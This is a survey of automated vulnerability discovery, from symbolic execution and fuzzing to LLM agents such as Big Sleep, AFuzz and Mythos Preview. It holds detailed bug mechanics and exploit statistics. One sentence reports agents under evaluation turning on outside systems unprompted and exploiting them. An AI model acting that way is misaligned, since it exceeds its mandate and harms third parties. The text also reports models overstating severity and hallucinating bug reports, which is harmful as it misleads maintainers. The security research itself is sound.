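Driller reduces path explosion by leaving most of the exploration to its fuzzer, AFL. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 100 characters and fails if exactly 25 of them are B. Since each character either is or is not a B, full symbolic execution faces up to 2¹⁰⁰ states. AFL keeps a rough count of how often each piece of code runs, which gives it some guidance because inputs with more Bs can count as new.

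Symbolic execution also has trouble when a program's behaviour depends on the operating system. If a program requests a file, its own code does not show what the system could return. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of code to model roughly 40 such system calls for KLEE. KLEE could also simulate failed calls, such as those caused by a full disk, which raised coverage of *pwd*, a program that prints the current folder, from 21% to 73%. SAGE and Driller follow real runs, but each run shows only one of the results the system could have returned.

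Pointers are also difficult, because if a program uses part of its input as a memory address, one instruction could refer to many places. King saw two ways to handle this in arrays, splitting the run into separate cases or storing a long conditional formula, and considered neither very satisfactory. KLEE copies the state for each object the pointer could refer to. When Driller reaches a write to an unknown address, it picks one possible address and ignores the others, which keeps the analysis manageable but can hide a bug.

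Some constraints are exact but practically impossible to solve. A cryptographic hash function turns data into a short value, and its designers try to make it infeasible to recover the data from that value. Suppose the toy parser stored only a hash of the tag BILL and compared it with the hash of the input's tag. The solver would have no easy equation to solve, and the best option would probably be brute force, trying all 4.3 billion tags. If the tag were long and random, neither approach would work. Ordinary checksums are less of a problem, since a tool can often keep the data fixed, let the program compute the checksum, and copy the result into the file.

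Solvers can fail on even simpler conditions. King pointed out that no theorem prover can settle every condition of the kind these programs produce. A tool may therefore follow a path that no real input can take. KLEE's users can rule out the resulting false alarms by rerunning the generated test on the original program.

KLEE can be too slow for large programs. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict KLEE's output by reading the code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80 short C programs with KLEE's results and tested it on 20 others. The model predicted the correct number of paths for four of the 20, and identified the path with the most conditions in four cases. For one 13-line program, KLEE found 180 paths and the model predicted 21.

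This is weak evidence about language models in general. The test used only 20 programs, so a 20% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Two of the four correct path identifications came from programs with identical length, path count and complexity, so those programs may be near-copies of each other. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a current code-reasoning agent could run KLEE. Still, the model did worst on programs with many paths, as one would expect from path explosion.

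### Guarantees up to a bound

When symbolic execution explores every path, it can establish results for all inputs, which sampling cannot do. Cadar and colleagues compared two ways of computing a remainder, one of which has a shortcut for powers of two. Exploring two paths was enough to show that the methods agree for every pair of numbers with a nonzero divisor. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 585 years at a billion pairs per second. According to King, exploring the whole tree of paths proves the program correct if the tree is finite and the tester has stated what counts as correct.

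Exploring every path is usually feasible only for inputs up to a limited size. Suppose a tester explored every path of the toy parser on files of up to 100 bytes, and the only crashes came from Fault A. That would rule out any other crash on files within that limit, whereas Böhme's estimate would only limit the probability of one. But the search would miss Fault B, because 65,536 entries do not fit in 100 bytes.

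Induction lets a proof cover every pass of a loop without following the passes one by one. One states a condition that should hold on every pass and shows that each pass preserves it. For the parser, the condition might be "the stored count equals the number of entries read so far". This is true at the start, and each new entry adds one to both numbers. The proof fails at 65,535 because the field cannot hold the next number. One can therefore find Fault B from the failed proof without exploring any of the 2^65,536 paths.

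Writing such proofs for real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzzing harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

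These guarantees rest on machine-checked proof, not on symbolic execution alone. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that checks every step and should reject any proof containing a mistake. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

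A bound of 64 MB is large enough to include Fault B, with room for almost 1,000 bytes per entry, but it would not cover an overflow like the one in libxml2, which needs more than 2 GB. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a model of Linux, whereas most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026) has since presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Both projects work on compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the result.

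Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing these well has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easier to produce. With Faults A and B repaired, the toy parser could be proved never to crash and still return other people's invoices, because Fault C ends in a normal exit.

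## Language models that reason about code

Coverage and path constraints cannot reveal Fault C, because recognising it requires knowing that invoices are private. A language model trained on large amounts of code and text may well have learned this, and since 2023 researchers have been building code-reasoning agents that use such knowledge. Most of the bugs these researchers have published in detail are still memory-safety bugs, partly because these are the easiest to confirm.

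### The working loop

Carlini and colleagues describe the procedure they used in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the FFmpeg bug.

1. The model ranks every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5.
2. Starting with the top-ranked files, each agent gets one file to focus on and a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. It works in an isolated environment that contains the source code and the running program.
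3. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, and runs the program to check. It can use a debugger or add its own debugging code, and it repeats this as often as it needs to.
4. It then reports either that it found no bug, or a bug with steps that reproduce it.
5. Another agent reviews the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

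Giving each agent a different file makes it less likely that hundreds of them report the same bug.

On the toy parser, an agent could find Fault A by reading the branch for the old format and seeing that it writes outside its block. It wouldn't have to search for the tag, which is in the source code. To find Fault B, it would have to notice that the count is stored in a 16-bit field and that nothing limits the number of entries. A few lines of Python would then produce a file with 65,536 entries. This takes one inference instead of a search through 2^65,536 paths, but the agent isn't guaranteed to find the fault, because it might overlook the field.

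Fault C is harder to verify. The agent can request another user's invoice and see that the parser returns it, but the parser doesn't crash, so the agent has no confirmation that this is wrong. Another part of the service may check ownership before calling the parser, in which case the report would be a false alarm.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

An early version of this loop was Naptime, which Google's security research team Project Zero began developing in 2023. Meta had tested language models by showing them a whole program and asking for an input that would break it, with no room to reason. The models did badly. Glazunov and Brand (2024) considered the test unrealistically hard, since human researchers form a hypothesis, try it and adjust. Naptime therefore let the models reason at length and gave them a code browser, Python, a debugger and a way to report success. The system automatically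 verified any success they reported.

On Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo with the original prompt scored 0.02 out of 1 with a single answer and 0.20 with the best of twenty. In Naptime it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with twenty. One attempt with reasoning and tools therefore scored far higher than the best of twenty guesses. On a harder set of memory bugs, after the team had removed an unintended easy solution, Naptime raised the score for twenty attempts from 0.32 to 0.55.

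Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one attempt, but this was very inefficient, so they recommend many independent attempts instead. They also thought the tools needed to improve substantially before they could help professionals much, because every test had a bug and an obvious way to reach it.

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) reports the agent's first find in real software, a vulnerability in the database engine SQLite. The team had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. One field in SQLite normally holds a column number but can also hold −1 as a special marker, much like the marker in FFmpeg's slice table. One function didn't handle the marker and wrote to memory before the start of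 a buffer. The developers fixed the bug on the day it was reported, before it reached an official release.

The agent started from a vague hypothesis about how SQLite handled certain queries. Its first test failed because an extension was missing. It then switched to another extension and triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. It explained the cause clearly only after the crash.

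Fuzzers had missed this bug partly because the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the extension concerned. The team then fuzzed the right version for 150 CPU-hours without finding it, but they used AFL, which is poorly suited to a text format like SQL. They thought it likely that "a target-specific fuzzer would be at least as effective". By 2026 this no longer held for V8, where Big Sleep was finding more vulnerabilities than Fuzzilli, according to Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI*. Google's Chrome team had by then built another agent system on Google's Gemini models.

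### Starting from a past bug

The SQLite experiment used variant analysis, which means starting from a known bug and looking for others like it. Google Project Zero thinks this suits language models better than an open-ended search because the agent starts from a concrete theory. For example, if the toy parser's maintainers fixed Fault B, an agent could use the fix to look for other counters that are too small for what they count, even in code that looks nothing like the parser.

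*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) introduces AFuzz, a system that does this on a large scale. It takes old security bugs from V8's public records and passes each one through four agents.

- The Analyzer reads the bug report, the patch and any test code, then writes down the root cause and how the bug works, step by step.
- The Investigator searches the current code for other places that might rest on the same mistaken assumption. For each one, it submits a hypothesis with a location and a possible way to reach it.
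- The Scenario Analyzer writes test programs and runs them on the engine, changing them until one demonstrates the bug or it gives up.
- The Validator reruns the successful tests and checks, for instance, that none of them depends on disabling a security feature.

AFuzz borrows a technique from coverage-guided fuzzers, which discard inputs that reach no new code. It records every pair of location and hypothesis it has investigated and discards repeats. If a new hypothesis concerns code within 20 lines of an old one, a smaller model decides whether the two are the same idea. AFuzz also picks past bugs that differ as much as possible from those it has already used. These measures reduced duplicated work, but Park and Yun could not show that they help find more bugs. In one comparison, 100 past bugs chosen for variety led to three new bugs, while 100 chosen at random led to six.

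AFuzz ran for about a month and processed about 750 of the 3,146 past bugs. It found 40 bugs in V8, three of which duplicated existing reports. V8's developers had fixed 28 of the other 37 by the time Park and Yun wrote their paper. AFuzz also used past V8 bugs to find 19 bugs in the engines of Firefox and Safari, one of which was a duplicate.

Starting from past bugs seems to have helped AFuzz. On equal budgets at three levels of reasoning effort, it found three, two and four bugs with past bugs to start from, and one, one and none without them. Dividing the work among four agents mattered less. Starting from 100 past bugs, the full pipeline found nine bugs, and a single agent with much the same instructions found eight because it split up the work on its own. The method needs detailed records of old bugs, which makers of closed-source software rarely publish.

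### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in code dating from 1998 in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The vulnerability, now patched, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Carlini and colleagues explain it in enough detail for a reader to follow the reasoning.

Under TCP, the sender numbers the data it sends and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. An extension to TCP lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, so that the sender only has to repeat the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. Each new acknowledgement can shrink or remove gaps, and it can also add one at the end of the list. The bug depends on three facts about this code:

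- OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This is normally harmless.
- If one acknowledgement removed the only gap on the list and also added a new one, the code would try to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and crash. This looked impossible, because the start of the range would have to lie both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far.
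- The numbers eventually wrap round to zero, so OpenBSD compared them as if they lay on a circle. Such a comparison is reliable only for numbers that are fairly close together.

A clock shows how the comparison can go wrong. Suppose one hour counts as earlier than another if it takes less than six hours to get from the first forward to the second. Then 1 is earlier than 3, as it should be, but 8 is both earlier than 1 and later than 3. Genuine TCP numbers are always close enough together to prevent this. But OpenBSD never checked the start of the range, so that number didn't have to be genuine, and the seemingly impossible condition could be met.

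Programmers know all three kinds of mistake well. The hard part was seeing that the missing check makes the comparison unreliable, which in turn makes the crash reachable. One of about a thousand runs over OpenBSD found this. The others produced several dozen less serious findings.

### Reports of bugs that do not exist

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state something plausible that has no basis. A hallucinated bug report can waste hours of a maintainer's time. In *SoK*, a review led by an author at NIST, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that the share of reports that maintainers confirmed ranged from about 5% at the data-transfer tool curl in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. The gap probably depends as much on who sent the reports as on the models. By October 2026, curl's maintainer, who had complained about invalid reports a year earlier, was describing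 a high volume of good ones.

An agent reports few hallucinated memory-safety bugs when it must first make the program fail under a sanitizer. Severity is harder to judge. Anthropic had 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings assessed, nearly all by independent security firms. The model had rated all of them high or critical. The assessors found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that severe, so more than a quarter were real bugs whose severity the model had overstated. Its ratings looked more accurate in an earlier sample of 198 reports, where Carlini and colleagues found that human experts agreed exactly with the model's rating 89% of the time.

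Lbath and colleagues rate systems on two scales. The scale for autonomy resembles the one for self-driving cars and depends on how much of the work people still do. The scale for correctness depends on the share of delivered results that hold up, with about nine in ten counting as expert level if nobody has published a rate for human experts. In early 2024, models mostly carried out single steps that people specified. Agents that planned the whole search appeared later that year, and these are some of the milestones since then:

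| Date | System | Role of people during the search | Reports that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RepoAudit, a research agent | preparing targets or helping when it got stuck | 94% |
| June 2025 | XBOW, a commercial agent | none | 72% |
| August 2025 | a research agent for Android apps | none | 97% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | none | 90.6% |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model | none | 94.5% |

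An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Mythos Preview's 90.6% received the highest correctness rating because experts and fuzzers had already examined the code for years. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the highest level of autonomy, at which an agent chooses its own targets. They turned to outside systems without anyone directing them to, then found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities there.

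These percentages come from different targets, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They also leave out missed bugs, which nobody can count in real software. An agent that correctly reported one bug and missed a hundred would score 100%. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that built the systems, and AI agents did the first round of scoring for the review. When two of the review's authors checked 16 recent ratings by scoring them independently, they agreed with the agents on autonomy in only ten cases. They then made their rules more explicit, had everything rescored, and agreed on the top level in 15 of 16.

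### Different runs find different bugs

Two runs of the same agent on the same code can produce quite different lists of bugs. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found in earlier runs and, for each one, ran it five more times on the past bug that had led to it. At high effort, the four-agent version found the bug again in 32 of 105 attempts, about 30%. If every bug had had that chance of being found, five attempts each should have recovered 17 or 18 of the 21. They recovered 15, so some bugs were probably much harder to find than others.

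In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured how consistently many models find the same vulnerabilities from one run to the next. ("Harness" in their title means the tools and instructions around a model, not a fuzzing harness.) They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software, twice each, on a program in commercial use whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. Of the vulnerabilities a model found in either run, the share it found in both ranged from 35% for the least consistent model to 83% for the most consistent.

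The runs found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities in total. No combination found more than 60% of them in its two runs, and 14% were found by only one model. Some cheaper models also found bugs that more expensive ones missed. Repeating the search and varying the model should therefore find more bugs, although there is still no way to tell how many remain.

### Finding a bug and recognising one

After Anthropic's announcement, the startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that AISLE's prompts described how the bugs worked. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software and so has an interest in the answer, ran its own test with five other models. Each model had eight attempts at the OpenBSD bug and eight at a bug in FreeBSD's file-sharing code, which was also in the announcement.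 Semgrep first gave the models the whole source file and then only the faulty function.

Given the whole OpenBSD file, the models did not fully explain the bug in any of the 40 attempts. Qwen 3.6 Plus named the right function every time, but only once as its main finding, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed the bug in all eight attempts. Given only the function, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the bug's three parts every time, and all three once. Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the bug. DeepSeek R1 listed all three parts in one attempt but then concluded that the code was safe.

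The same gap appeared with the FreeBSD bug. When given the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified it as faulty in every attempt. Only GPT-5.4 made the bug its main finding when given the file, and it did so in two of eight attempts. Even the file is a large hint, since an operating system has thousands of files.

Semgrep's test is good evidence that recognising a bug is much easier than finding it, but weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found these two bugs. A model that finds a bug in one attempt out of ten still has a 43% chance of missing it eight times in a row. Mythos Preview had about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, with agents that could test suspected bugs, whereas Semgrep used a single simple prompt.

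How much a detailed prompt helps also depends on the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of which functions call which. With the detailed prompt, Gemma 4, a small model, found 86% more vulnerabilities, weighted by severity, while GPT-5.5 found only 2% more.

### Do the models only match known patterns?

Sceptics argue that a model can seem to understand vulnerabilities when it only recognises code that resembles known examples. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) traces this objection to work by Risse and Böhme, who found that the best detectors of the time relied on features unrelated to the vulnerability. These detectors couldn't tell a vulnerable function from its patched version, though a model that understood the flaw should be able to. In later tests on PrimeVul, a benchmark that includes such pairs, general-purpose language models rarely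 judged both versions correctly.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found the same weakness in models fine-tuned on vulnerable code. The models flagged patched functions as vulnerable because the functions still did the same job as the originals. Training with explicit reasoning made the models more robust. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), ten models had to give reasons for their verdicts. The reason was wrong for 35% of the 1,172 correct verdicts. Telling the models which type of vulnerability to consider reduced this to 26%.

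Carlini and colleagues reply that a model cannot have memorised a bug that nobody knew about. This rules out that the model remembered the OpenBSD bug, but a new bug can still be of a familiar type, and AFuzz looks for such bugs. Galea Curmi and Wilde concede that the models in their study may have seen the program's source code, or related bugs, in training. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said that it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability.

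So the models may well be matching patterns, as human experts often do. For a tester, it matters more whether a model can recognize that a pattern applies in unfamiliar code and work out an input that proves it. AFuzz, for example, drew on a past bug to find a 16-bit truncation bug in a different compiler, using a test in a different language. A yes-or-no verdict on one function can be right by luck, but it is hard to crash a program on purpose without getting the details right. The results on verdicts are therefore weak evidence about agents that test their hypotheses by running the program. They are more worrying for bugs like Fault C, where there is no crash to expose a fluent but mistaken explanation.

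### How much the newest models add

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It treated finding a vulnerability as a separate skill from exploiting it, for instance to take control of a program, and found a clear gain in exploitation. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In Anthropic's own test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

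Epoch AI found the gain in discovery much less clear. In May 2026, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also funded a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same effort. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors.

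One of Anthropic's benchmarks comes closer to a fair comparison, because it runs each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview produced 595. This suggests that the newer model is better at discovery too. However, the benchmark also rewards skill at exploitation, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how much computation each run used.

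Other models have caught up quickly. In a test by Anthropic, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, developed complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months across twelve security benchmarks.

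## How a tester recognises a failure

However good a search is, it can only find failures that its oracle recognises. Suppose a random test triggers a fault with probability *p*, and the oracle then flags it with probability *q*. The chance of finding the fault in *n* independent tests is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

For Fault A, *p* is 1/2³² and *q* is 1, so the search is slow and a faster fuzzer helps. For Fault C, *p* is almost 1, but an oracle that detects only crashes has *q* = 0, so the formula gives zero for every *n*. Using a solver or a language model to choose the inputs for Fault C would change only *p*, so the result would still be zero.

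To find Fault C, somebody has to state the missing rule, for example as an assertion in the parser that the invoice belongs to the user requesting it. Even a crude fuzzer would then find the fault almost immediately, as long as its harness passes that user's identity to the parser.

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary ones, which are specific to one program. Memory safety is universal, while "every voter can only vote once" is arbitrary. One oracle can check a universal property in millions of programs, but each arbitrary property needs its own, and often nobody has written the property down.

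### Crashes and sanitizers

The simplest oracle is a crash. The operating system stops a program that tries to use memory it has no access to, but many smaller errors don't cause a crash. If a program reserves ten bytes and writes an eleventh, the extra byte may land in unused space or in another variable, and the program keeps running. AddressSanitizer catches this by putting forbidden zones around each block of memory and checking every read and write. It works without a description of what the program is for, but it only enforces the boundaries it tracks, so it missed the libslirp leak.

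Sanitizers have also made it much easier to trust language models' reports of memory-safety bugs, because the tester can run the input a model supplies instead of relying on its explanation. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues focused on memory corruption for this reason when they used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software.

The collaboration with Mozilla on Firefox shows how much this helped. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how three Anthropic researchers checked the first bug by hand. By the time they had submitted it, Opus 4.6 had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each crash. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 reports they sent were true positives. In FFmpeg, several hundred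 runs of Mythos Preview had produced no false positives by April 2026.

None of the 112 reports was a false alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still very low. But real bugs aren't always dangerous. The Firefox work found 22 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity.

An oracle can also help during the search. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best when it has a "task verifier", their term for a trusted check of an agent's work.

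### Comparing one answer with another

When there is no universal rule to check, a tester can use differential testing, which looks for disagreement between two programs that should do the same thing. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a Rust library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or just b". In the text "zabb", the first match should be the whole word, but an older version of the library returned only "b". The library didn't crash, and another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle, meaning a way to tell that the result was wrong.

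A tester who doesn't know the correct output usually writes a second version of the program that is slow but simple, runs both on the same random inputs, and compares the answers. matklad's small fuzzer for the library found a different bug before it found the intended one. matklad admits that this is weak evidence about fuzzing in general, because the target was known in advance. matklad also argues that designers of reliable systems should make sure testers have an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the system's behaviour is correct. For instance, the developers of the database TigerBeetle exposed its internal timestamps so that outside testers could find bugs more easily.

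Two programs can also disagree when neither is wrong. In C, some operations, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large, have undefined results, and compilers can handle these cases differently. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii therefore use a generator that produces only random programs free of undefined behaviour. Conversely, both programs may contain the same mistake. If the invoice service had a second parser whose author had also forgotten the ownership check, the two parsers would agree on every request.

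Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester runs it on related inputs and checks that the outputs have the expected relationship. For a sine function, sin(π − *x*) must equal sin(*x*), so a tester can look for errors without knowing the sine of any particular number. However, a function that always returns zero would pass this test.

A metamorphic test could find Fault C by having two different users request invoice 17, one after the other. If invoices are private, at most one user should receive it, but the faulty parser gives it to both. The tester doesn't need to know who owns the invoice, but does need to know that two users may never share one. If the service let customers share invoices with their accountants, this test would raise false alarms.

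Property-based testing checks a general rule on many generated inputs. An ordinary test of a sorting function might check that [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, gives the equivalent property, which is that no number in the output is larger than the next one. The tester describes the kind of input, here any list of integers, and a tool called Hypothesis searches for a list that breaks the rule.

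Testers can easily write a property that is too weak. For example, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that a sorting function's output must be in order. A second rule, that the output must contain the same values as the input, would catch this. But if the rule compares the values as sets, which ignore repeats, it would still accept a function that turns [1, 1] into [1]. The tester has to compare how often each value occurs.

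### An oracle for one browser feature

Some logic bugs matter enough to justify building a dedicated oracle. Chrome and Firefox keep each website in a separate process, a security measure called site isolation. An attacker who takes over one site's process should still be unable to read the cookies that log the user in to another site. A central browser process passes data to the others, so it must keep track of which process belongs to which site. If that record is wrong, it may send a process another site's data. AddressSanitizer misses this because no memory access is out of bounds.

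In Drescher, Klein and Johns (2026), in *Are your Sites Truly Isolated?*, the researchers went through 1,328 bug reports and found 39 vulnerabilities that broke site isolation. They attributed 28 of these to missing checks, the same kind of mistake as Fault C. They then built a fuzzer that generates web pages for an attacker's site and a victim's site and simulates an attacker who has already taken over one process. Two oracles watch the browser:

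- The leak sanitizer looks for a known secret value. The fuzzer stores this value in the victim site's cookies and other data, and the oracle raises an alarm if it arrives in the attacker's process.
- The process sanitizer labels each process with the first site that uses it. It raises an alarm if a page from another site later runs there.

These oracles can be simple because the fuzzer created the pages and can identify the site each page and secret belongs to. A tester could do the same with the invoice service by putting a unique phrase in each test user's invoices and reporting a failure if that phrase appears in a response to anyone else. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) recommends building such oracles as small patches to the program under test. Each patch checks a rule that must hold in every run, so the tester doesn't have to predict the correct output for each input.

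To measure how often the oracles fail, Drescher and colleagues tested them on eight known vulnerabilities. The oracles caught seven and missed one, because the leaked data reached the attacker's process by a route the leak sanitizer did not monitor. The miss rate was 12.5%, but with only eight cases the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 53%. There were no false alarms, which is expected from the design, since a benign victim page never sends its secret to the attacker and any arrival is therefore a real leak.

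The fuzzer then ran for two weeks on each browser, with 50 copies at once, and found four security bugs. The most serious, in Firefox, could have given an attacker complete control over another site's page. The other three were leaks, one of which was an instance of a problem Firefox's developers already knew about. Four bugs is a modest total for a month of fuzzing on that scale, but the usual sanitizers would have missed all of them.

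Known bugs are a convenient way to test an oracle, but sometimes there are too few. Regehr and Livinskii had this problem with Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's optimisation preserves what a function does. They could find false alarms by running Alive2 on many optimisations and examining each error it reported. Missed errors were harder to test for, because the compiler rarely makes mistakes. They generated pairs of slightly different functions, kept those that gave different results when run, and checked whether Alive2 detected the difference.

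### Letting a model infer the rules

Writing a separate oracle for each feature takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried giving this work to language models. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads Python code and its documentation and infers properties that should hold. It writes these as tests for Hypothesis, which searches by brute force for inputs that break them. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is wrong. If a test passes, it checks whether the test could have failed at all. In one run, it noticed that its test suppressed every error. After it removed the suppression, the test failed and revealed a bug.

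The agent's instructions allow it to test only properties for which it has explicit evidence, such as the code's documentation or how other code uses it. One such property was that random numbers drawn from the Wald distribution can't be negative. In NumPy, a library for numerical work, rounding errors sometimes made them so. In a cloud-computing library, the agent tested whether the pieces of a split dictionary could be put back together. They couldn't, because the function kept returning the first piece. The maintainers have fixed both bugs. Neither caused a crash, and the agent recognised both because the output broke a rule it had inferred.

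Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 100 Python packages and got 984 reports. After Opus 4.1 scored the reports, they set aside the lowest fifth and reviewed a random sample of 50 from the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Both shares are probably lower among all 984, since the sample excluded the worst-scoring reports. They then used what they learned to write a better scoring guide. Of the 21 reports that received full marks, 18 were valid (86%), and 17 of those were worth reporting.

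Even the reviewers found it hard to recognise a bug. Two of them scored the sample independently before discussing it, and their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges of AI models' answers face a similar difficulty. By contrast, two people who run the same crashing input under AddressSanitizer rarely disagree about whether the tool reported an error.

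Some of the false alarms came from rules that seemed reasonable but were not what the programmers intended. The agent tested whether a date library always puts Easter on a Sunday, and found years in the Julian calendar when it doesn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because calendar systems differ. The agent also inferred from the code and the name LookupDict that an object should behave like a Python dictionary, but the maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was not meant to. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

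Other false alarms happen because the agent looked at too little of the system. In *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, the database company Materialize reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 in limited tests but raised fewer false alarms. Opus 4.7 examined more of the surrounding code to make sure that each bug could be triggered through the whole system.

### Four methods without a general oracle

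In December 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs without a general-purpose oracle. The simplest methods worked best. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux*, lists the four:

- agentic code review, in which the model reads the code and looks for violations of its rules;
- informal correctness proofs, in which the model tries to argue that the code obeys a rule, so that a gap in the argument can point to a bug;
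- fuzzing with a language model's assistance;
- symbolic execution driven by a language model.

The researchers tested all four on 21 logic bugs made public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression library zstd, and one in Brotli, another compression library. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before each fix. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The grader used differential testing, with the fixed version as the second implementation. It ran each input on the versions before and after the fix and counted the bug as found if the results differed.

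In the blind trials, the model had to work out the relevant rule from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Bugs found blind, out of 21 | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of which the engine confirmed |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

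The difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but the gap between these two methods and the others is too large to be. Supplying the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for proofs. This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 missed many bugs because it didn't know which rule to check, rather than because it couldn't follow the code. But the supplied rule was also a hint about where to look, because a large program has to obey thousands of rules and the researchers gave the model the one that the code broke.

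More surprisingly, fuzzing found just one bug even after the researchers supplied the missing rule, which suggests that the rule's absence wasn't the only obstacle. Either the model failed to turn the rules into working checks, or the fuzzer rarely generated the right inputs. Symbolic execution also seems to have added little, since the model found its 13 bugs by reading the code and the engine could confirm only two.

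The test also doesn't measure how many false alarms each method would give a maintainer. A run scored the same whether it submitted only the input that triggered the bug or submitted 999 harmless inputs as well. With so many attempts allowed, some successes may have been luck, although the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule.

Newer models did much better at blind code review. Of the 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models may have seen these bugs in training, so the researchers also asked each model about them without showing it the code.

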